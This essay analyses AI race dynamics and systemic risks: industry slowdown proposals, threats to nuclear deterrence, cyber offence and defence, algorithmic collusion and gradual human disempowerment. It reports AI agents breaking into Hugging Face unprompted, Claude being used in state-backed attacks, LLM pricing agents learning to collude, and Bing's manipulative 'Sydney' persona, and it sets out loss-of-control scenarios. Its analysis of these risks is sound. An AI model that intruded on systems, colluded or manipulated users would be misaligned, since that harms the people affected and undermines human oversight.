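On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

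The real sacrifice is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research inside the company continues and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay also came when Anthropic was moving unusually fast. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. ABC News adds that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

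Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market. However, a broker began recommending the shares that day and the company joined an MSCI share index, according to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

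### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, which is a smaller request than a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge matters in a collective action problem because a company that wants to slow down may not know that its rivals do too.

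Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, went further and proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
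- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too.

The evaluators would give developers a way to make their promises believable, which the race model lacks. But the model also implies that publishing everything the evaluators learn could be dangerous. A report that a company follows its safety rules may reassure its rivals, while a report that it is developing models twice as fast as before pressures them to speed up. METR published a finding of the second kind about Anthropic. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting safety practices in detail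 and withholding what they learn about capabilities, though regulators and the public have good reasons to want both.

Competition law may also prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. It generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less, because customers tend to lose when they do. A joint slowdown could count as a cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful. Competition pushes companies to offer better and cheaper products as well as to cut their testing, so a court would have to distinguish an agreement to test properly from an agreement to keep prices up.

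Critics suspect that the leading AI companies would benefit from any slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning and objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't, according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

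The race model suggests that the proposal may be worthwhile even if its critics are right about who benefits. In the example with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, a binding agreement on full safety raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. The leader gains more, but the runner-up also gains and the disaster doesn't happen. Sacks's objection then becomes a question of where the rules should start to apply. Amodei wants them to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that is.

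On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments *AISN #83* describes as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A voluntary accord can spread good practice, but each signatory still has the same incentive to cut corners when a rival gets close.

By the end of November, both leading laboratories wanted more than that. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a power to block models that lack matching safeguards. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei would have the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's leaders proposed setting thresholds for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people,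 and requiring companies to prove they have safeguards before crossing each one. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also defends competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. UA.News observes that the post doesn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan.

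Governments have been less willing than companies to slow down. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports both reactions and concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen.

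Trump and Xi Jinping did agree that month on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel might keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and over time it might lower e a little, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

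### Is "race" the right word?

Unlike a typical race, AI development may have no finishing line or single winner. Companies release one AI model after another, several sell to the same customers at once, and a laboratory that falls behind in spring may be ahead by autumn. If that continues, the race model's assumption that coming first is decisive is wrong, and calling AI development a race exaggerates how much a developer loses by taking an extra month.

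One reply is that people act on what they believe about the prize. The general staffs of 1914 hurried because they thought the first army to mobilise might win, and most of the danger came from that belief, whether or not it was correct. Another reply is that a lead in AI could become more decisive than it has been. If a company's models speed up its research, as METR thinks they now do at Anthropic, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. This is a serious argument, but nobody has yet seen such a lead become permanent.

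Talk of a race may also help cause one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives his company more influence over the others' standards but "also accelerates the field". He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and statements like that can raise enmity on both sides. In the worked example, raising enmity (e) from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the chance of disaster.

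Amodei argues in his defence that companies can also compete to be responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is better evidence that companies compete this way, but it is only one promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low.

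Karpf accepts that the companies are racing but denies that they have to, since regulation can change what the market rewards. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe the same pressure because they want help resisting it. Trump also starts from the fact that nobody wants to be second, but he uses it quite differently. A government or company that says it is racing only because its rivals are should be willing to slow down if they verifiably do so too. If it refuses, it must have other reasons for racing.

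## How can AI that works as intended make a system less stable?

A system is stable if it settles after a disturbance. Europe in 1914 was unstable because one country's mobilisation pushed the next to mobilise, and efficient railways made this worse. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, and markets where many programs react to one another.

### Nuclear deterrence

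A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after suffering one. The weapons it would use, which must survive the attack, are called second-strike forces. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so several countries also keep missiles on submarines, which can hide in the ocean for months. While both sides have such forces, neither gains by attacking first, and a leader who receives an ambiguous warning can wait for better information.

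Better tracking threatens this arrangement. A submarine makes faint noises and slightly disturbs the water and the magnetic field around it. A single sensor records mostly background noise, but software that combines readings from thousands of sensors might pick out the submarine. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

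Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and a rival finds each of them independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, the rival finds all ten in about 0.1 per cent of cases (0.5 to the tenth power). At 0.9 it finds all ten in about 35 per cent of cases, and at 0.99 in about 90 per cent. Most of the danger therefore comes with the last few improvements in tracking. A small fleet has much less protection. Britain has four missile submarines and often only one on patrol, so a rival with a 0.5 probability of finding that submarine would find everything Britain has at sea half the time.

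Even a state that wants only to defend itself may strike first if it can track its rival's submarines. Suppose its leader puts the loss from being attacked first at 100 and believes the rival will attack with probability q. The expected loss from waiting is 100q. If the rival's submarines are safe, striking first brings retaliation that also causes a loss of 100, so waiting is better unless an attack is certain. But if tracking lets a first strike destroy enough of the rival's force to cut the loss to 60, striking looks better once q exceeds 0.6. If the loss falls to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2.

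The rival can also work out that its opponent now needs less suspicion to strike, so it has more reason to expect a strike and to consider one itself. The economist Thomas Schelling described this reinforcing loop in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

A country that fears losing its submarines has other options, but some are also dangerous. For example, it could plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A policy of launching on warning gives people less time for that kind of judgement.

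There are several good reasons to doubt that tracking will get this far:

- **Decoys and countermeasures.** The hider can use AI too. A navy could send out drones that sound like submarines, and software could work out which signals would mislead the enemy's software. Edward Geist develops this argument in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a book from 2023.
- **Finding a submarine is not the same as sinking it.** If the rival finds each submarine with probability 0.99 but an attack on a located submarine works only nine times in ten, the chance of destroying all ten falls from 90 to 32 per cent.
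- **Partial knowledge.** The attacker can't rehearse the real operation, so its leader wouldn't know whether the true probability was 0.9 or 0.99. Even at 0.99, at least one submarine escapes about one time in ten, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If one new sensor works against every submarine of a certain design, a 0.9 probability of finding each submarine could mean a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten, instead of 35 per cent. But the rival might find none if a single countermeasure defeats that sensor.

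Cold War history also provides some evidence against the theory. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) shows that the United States was much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most scholars had assumed. The Soviet navy moved many of its missile submarines closer to home, where it could protect them, and no nuclear war followed. So deterrence can survive a good deal of vulnerability, although one superpower rivalry is a small sample.

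*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study, judged that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s, even with countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, were more doubtful that AI would end mutual deterrence, because an attacker would have to succeed against every part of an arsenal at once.

Leaders might overestimate what the other side can do and act on that belief. Geist and Lohn reported that this concern came up in expert workshops in their 2018 study for the research organisation RAND, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) similarly argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the belief alone that power is shifting could raise the chance of armed conflict.

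So far, the case that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence rests only on reasoning. No country is known to have lost its second-strike forces to AI tracking, and nobody can run an experiment that would settle the question. The calculation about early strikes is sound if the tracking works, but it is much less certain that tracking will work against an opponent who is trying to hide.

### Cyber conflict

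In a security dilemma, one country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe, so they arm as well and the first country ends up no safer. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis identified two conditions that make the dilemma worse. One is that what he called the offence-defence balance favours attack, meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. The other is that nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

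Cyber operations meet the second condition. A government that wants early warning of an attack may break into a rival's network to learn its plans. If the rival discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare sabotage, as Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. AI adds to the problem because a model that finds weaknesses in software is equally useful for fixing them and for exploiting them.

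It's harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Imagine a bank whose software has 100 weaknesses. The bank finds and fixes 95, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining five. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is then 67 per cent. If AI doubles the attacker's chance of finding each weakness to 40 per cent and the bank does nothing, the chance of finding at least one rises to 92 per cent. But if the bank also uses AI and fixes 99 weaknesses, the attacker has only a 40 per cent chance of finding the last one, so the bank is safer than it was before either side used AI.

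*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) describes a general version of this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later, once the defenders have closed nearly every gap. The transition could therefore be more dangerous than the period after it.

Evidence from 2026 shows rapid progress on both sides. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) summarises tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a task that involved working out how a piece of software functions, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The newest models were also the first to complete both of AISI's harder simulated attacks on small company networks, although nobody was defending those networks.

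Defenders have benefited too. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

But finding a weakness is only the start of defending against it. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of its candidates, or about 7 per cent, to the software's maintainers. A defender has to check that each weakness is real, write a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything else. An attacker can skip most of this and needs only one weakness that somebody overlooked. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, adds in the speech *Agents of change* that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs. Each fix therefore increases the danger for anyone who is slow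 to install it.

For now, defenders may have easier access to the best models, because developers restrict who can use them. The Bank of England expects these restrictions to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Models that anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind, and their safeguards are often easy to remove. The Bank considers three scenarios without saying which side will win. In one, defenders stay ahead. In another, large firms cope but shared suppliers spread disruption. In the third, unfixed weaknesses pile up and a system-wide attack becomes more likely.

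When the Bank finished this assessment on 26 June, AISI's tests had not shown reliable attacks on well-defended real targets. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion shows that an AI system can get into a real company's computers without anyone telling it to, though one case doesn't show that such attacks are reliable. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, later said such incidents reinforced its call for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

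States are also using AI in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few.

Researchers have observed AI-assisted attacks and AI-assisted defence, and have measured both in controlled tests. Nobody has yet shown that the overall balance favours attackers. The idea of a security dilemma in which AI pushes two states into a conflict neither wanted is still theoretical, though it is more plausible than the nuclear case because the capabilities already exist.

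### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their official account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

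Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs, run by high-frequency traders who hold contracts very briefly, bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

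During one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Individual shares took longer to settle, because many firms' systems had paused when prices moved sharply. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

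The causes are still disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the investment company's orders made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while its program was running. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the following year. However, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his orders probably did not cause the 2010 flash crash, and he had used the same trick on other days when no crash followed.

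The structural reading doesn't depend much on resolving this disagreement. Whichever trader started the fall, many other firms' programs enlarged it, and most of those programs did what their owners had designed them to do. The crash is the best observed example of instability from interacting automated systems, but these programs followed fairly simple rules, so the crash is indirect evidence about modern AI. A system that can reason about why prices are falling might decide to wait, or it might decide to sell before the others, as might every other system reading the same news.

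### When many firms share one model

Suppose ten lenders each use a different model to judge borrowers, and each model is badly wrong in one year out of 20 on average. If the errors are independent, all ten models are wrong in the same year about once in ten trillion years. If all ten lenders use the same model, they are all wrong together once every 20 years on average.

Ten lenders make an average of 0.5 errors a year between them, whether they share a model or use independent ones. With independent models, no lender is wrong in 60 per cent of years, and with a shared model this rises to 95 per cent. A regulator who inspected the lenders during those years might think the system had become safer. But when all ten lenders fail together, nobody can take on their customers, as the other nine could if only one failed.

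Each lender may still have a good reason to choose the shared model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that firms can each do better by adopting the most accurate algorithm, yet make worse decisions overall than if they had used different, less accurate ones. This collective action problem can arise without any sudden shock.

Buying models from different suppliers may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Ten lenders using ten different models could therefore still be much closer to sharing one model than to making independent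 errors.

These results come from mathematics and from tests of models, and nobody has yet linked a financial crisis to a shared language model. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, hospitals and banks, because they all ran the same program. Breeden cites the outage as an example of how fixing software can disrupt many firms.

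### Prices that rise without an agreement

Programs can also cause harm by settling into a pattern that is stable but bad for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and learned which were most profitable, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

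The programs nevertheless learned to charge high prices, typically earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit they would have made by acting as a single monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high level. So the programs had learned to respond to undercutting in a way that made it unprofitable. Human sellers who fix prices use the same threat of retaliation, but competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and here there was none.

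Critics replied that this was very different from a real market. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the learning method worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and a shop that experimented with its prices for that long would lose a lot of money first.

Language models weaken that objection because they are already trained when sellers start using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that sellers based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a simulated market. Their instructions didn't mention collusion, but small changes to the wording affected how high the prices went.

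The best evidence from a real market is the study of German petrol stations that Hammond and colleagues use as a case study. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The economists who ran the study had to infer from price movements which stations used the software, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. The experiments are stronger evidence that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

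*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies these ideas to other systems. It looks for emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and can't be deduced from the parts alone. One of its two scenarios is an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. The agents could all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an agreement, cause chaotic price movements, or develop ways of communicating with each other. The other is a welfare system in which interacting agents end up scoring citizens although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

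Darius and colleagues built these scenarios from existing research and did not run them as experiments, so we can't tell from the study how likely any scenario is. The study is still useful as a list of things to test before connecting such agents to a real grid.

### The Bank of England's warnings

All of these mechanisms could arise in finance, where trading agents could react to one another, share a model and learn to collude. The Bank of England discussed the subject repeatedly in 2026 and was consistently more worried about future risks than current ones.

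The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. One reason was that firms thought the systems too hard to interpret and predict. But the committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved and firms changed their view.

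It also raised the structural concern that a firm's private incentives may not reflect costs to others, such as markets more prone to sharp movements. If a firm's agent trades faster than its rivals', the firm keeps the profit, but a crash hurts everyone in the market.

Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. Breeden (2026) rejected that charge in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She said the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI traders would herd, meaning all buy or sell together. The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of the year, which would allow regulators to oversee them. The government had designated none by the time of the letter.

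In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. She suggested studying market-wide safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence for this idea. But on 24 August 2015, safeguards that US regulators had introduced after the flash crash halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

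In July the Bank of England found that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. It asked whether regulators could see and contain the collective behaviour of many agents, even if each firm understood its own agents. In Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements and other partners, it is observing how agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

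In November, FPC member Jonathan Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the FPC examined what could happen when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

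These warnings rest on the experience of 2010, experiments with much simpler markets and reasoning about incentives, not on a crash that AI agents have already caused. The Bank itself found that firms have held back, which is a kind of balancing loop, since distrust of the technology limits how much damage it can do. That protection will weaken as the systems become more reliable, because each firm will have less reason to hold back, even if the danger from all of them acting together has not changed.

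## How could many small changes add up to a loss of human control?

Financial firms are reluctant to let AI make their core decisions, but that reluctance could fade gradually, and so could similar caution elsewhere. A bank might use a model to approve small loans, a ministry might use one to summarise its options, and a newspaper might use one to choose its headlines. Each change may be an improvement, and nobody would call it a loss of control. But each could make the next more likely and harder to undo, until people can no longer change course, even though they never decided to give up that ability.

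Whether this happens depends on how the changes affect one another. Analysts often use causal loop diagrams to work that out.

### How to read a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram shows quantities joined by arrows, each marked with a plus or a minus sign. A plus sign means that the two quantities move in the same direction, so if the first rises, the second ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. A minus sign means that they move in opposite directions.

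Take a driver who starts using a navigation app. The more she uses it, the less she learns about the streets, and the less she knows about the streets, the more she uses the app. Both arrows have a minus sign:

app use → (−) knowledge of the streets → (−) app use

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. This loop has two, so it is reinforcing, and the driver's reliance on the app keeps growing.

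She may also notice that the app sends her into traffic jams. More use means more jams (+), more jams mean less trust in the app (−), and less trust means less use (+). That loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

Systems analysts also call reinforcing loops "positive feedback" and balancing loops "negative feedback", whether the results are good or bad. The diagram shows the direction of each influence but not its strength, so these two loops alone aren't enough to tell whether the driver will end up helpless without her app.

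### Pilditch's trap

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes what could happen when governments and companies ask language models for help with problems whose answers are hard to check. Reasoning under uncertainty means drawing conclusions about the future from incomplete or unreliable information. The paper focuses on problems such as national security and food supply, which involve more combinations of actions and events than anyone can work through. Some of the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited computing power.

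His running example is Organisation A, a government body that forecasts geopolitics and recommends policies. Seven links draw it into the trap:

1. Problem opacity. So much is unknown that the analysts seldom learn whether a forecast was sound. The difficulty tempts them to ask a language model.
2. Misplaced trust. The model's forecasts seem plausible and nothing clearly contradicts them, so some policy-makers start recommending the model to colleagues.
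3. Less human capability. Forecasting by hand now looks like a waste of money. The organisation cuts it back and loses the skills it would need to spot a bad forecast.
4. More convincing AI. New versions of the model are cheaper and more persuasive, though not necessarily more accurate. The remaining sceptics among the analysts give in.
5. Widespread uptake. Other organisations adopt the model so as not to fall behind, and people take its popularity as a sign that it works.
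6. Uniform decisions. Organisations that share an adviser also share its blind spots. In Pilditch's example, the model recommends the same piece of land to two neighbouring countries, and neither will back down.
7. Interdependent problems. The organisation restricts trade because it wrongly expects a pandemic, and a food that depended on trade runs short. Side effects like this make the future harder to predict, which leads back to the first link.

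Pilditch draws the links as a row of boxes with arrows running forwards and backwards. His arrows have no signs, but it is easy to add them to part of the chain:

trust → (+) use → (−) staff skill → (+) errors caught → (−) trust

The two minus signs make this a reinforcing loop, of the kind that Kilian calls deleterious.

Pilditch argues that harm grows faster than use, because the links increase the number of decisions, the chance that each is wrong and the harm each mistake does. Suppose an organisation bases 100 decisions a year on a model, 10 per cent are wrong, and each mistake costs $1 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If all three figures double, it rises to $80 million.

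This loop works only while errors stay hidden. Forecasters who relied on a bad weather model would notice its errors within days and stop trusting it. The loop is therefore much more dangerous in long-range strategy, including the scenarios that planners now ask models to write, than in work with quick results.

Two other works suggest why people might trust AI most in the cases they are least able to check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that a decision by a system with a stated objective looks more legitimate than an official's personal judgement, even when the subject is too complex for anyone to check the result. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that when similar AI agents share a mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation, so an official who consults three of them may become more certain of a wrong answer.

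Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Pilditch allowed for that. He considers it quite feasible that AI will become better than people at this kind of reasoning, and he says users can escape the trap if they know how accurate their tools are. But a better model could make the trap worse if users' confidence grew faster than the model's accuracy.

Pilditch's account is weaker on how much worse the new situation would be. He spends much of a chapter on the biases of human forecasters, so the analysts the model replaces may not have been very good. If the model is no worse than they were, a single organisation loses little by switching. More of the danger then comes from the sixth link, since analysts in different ministries at least tend to make different mistakes. Pilditch supports the links with psychology and systems theory but doesn't measure their strength, so the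 trap is still a hypothesis. Someone could test it by comparing the accuracy of models' and analysts' forecasts.

He also observes that the same loops could do good. If an organisation checks its models carefully and gets better results, others may copy it for the same competitive reasons.

### Gradual disempowerment

In Pilditch's trap, people lose the ability to judge advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each. For this to happen, people and institutions only have to keep following their local incentives, and no AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone.

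The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more and is easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

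Their economic example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by supplying it, and she can pay because her own work has value to others. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. States similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse orders.

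Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, have been cited as evidence of what happens when governments need their people less. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. But political scientists dispute how general this is. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although every oil state still needs people to run it.

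The next premise is that AI could remove the need for people much more completely than earlier machines did. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can do that too, displaced workers may have no more complex jobs to move into. Firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower than their rivals. They would also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for each employee, which they wouldn't have to do for each AI system. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it and fewer employers will pay for training, which makes AI more necessary. This is another reinforcing loop, and it can start before the AI is good enough to do the job.

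AI may also act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. Media companies already profit from content that people find hard to put down, and AI could test far more versions of it than human editors can.

Culture is the least obvious of the three cases. In the past, beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and repeat ideas themselves, so this safeguard is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

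Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check. For instance, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government's payments while the government no longer depended on their taxes, so they would have to hope that it stayed responsive to them. Companies enriched by AI could also lobby the government and advertise to the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

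In the milder version of this outcome, people are richer than they are today but no longer decide much. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities even though their country looks wealthy.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that people lose influence as they become less needed. Pensioners seldom work, yet they are a powerful group of voters in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. But that leaves open how long laws and habits would protect people once their work was no longer needed.

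According to the argument, the loss would also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) helps to explain why by distinguishing between having the right to take a task back from AI and being able to do so in practice. A hospital may have full legal authority to switch off its scheduling system, but it can't easily use that authority if nobody remembers how to run the wards without the system. The paper adds that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can keep delegation reversible. All of these cost money every year, though, so a hospital that drops them will look more efficient until it needs them.

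### The production web and the perfect storm

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how the economic part of this process could unfold. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. At first it sells people plenty of cheap goods, but eventually it uses up the farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

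Critch tells the story three ways. In one version software replaces the managers first, and in another it replaces the engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries relax theirs. All three versions end the same way because competition would reward whoever took the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going.

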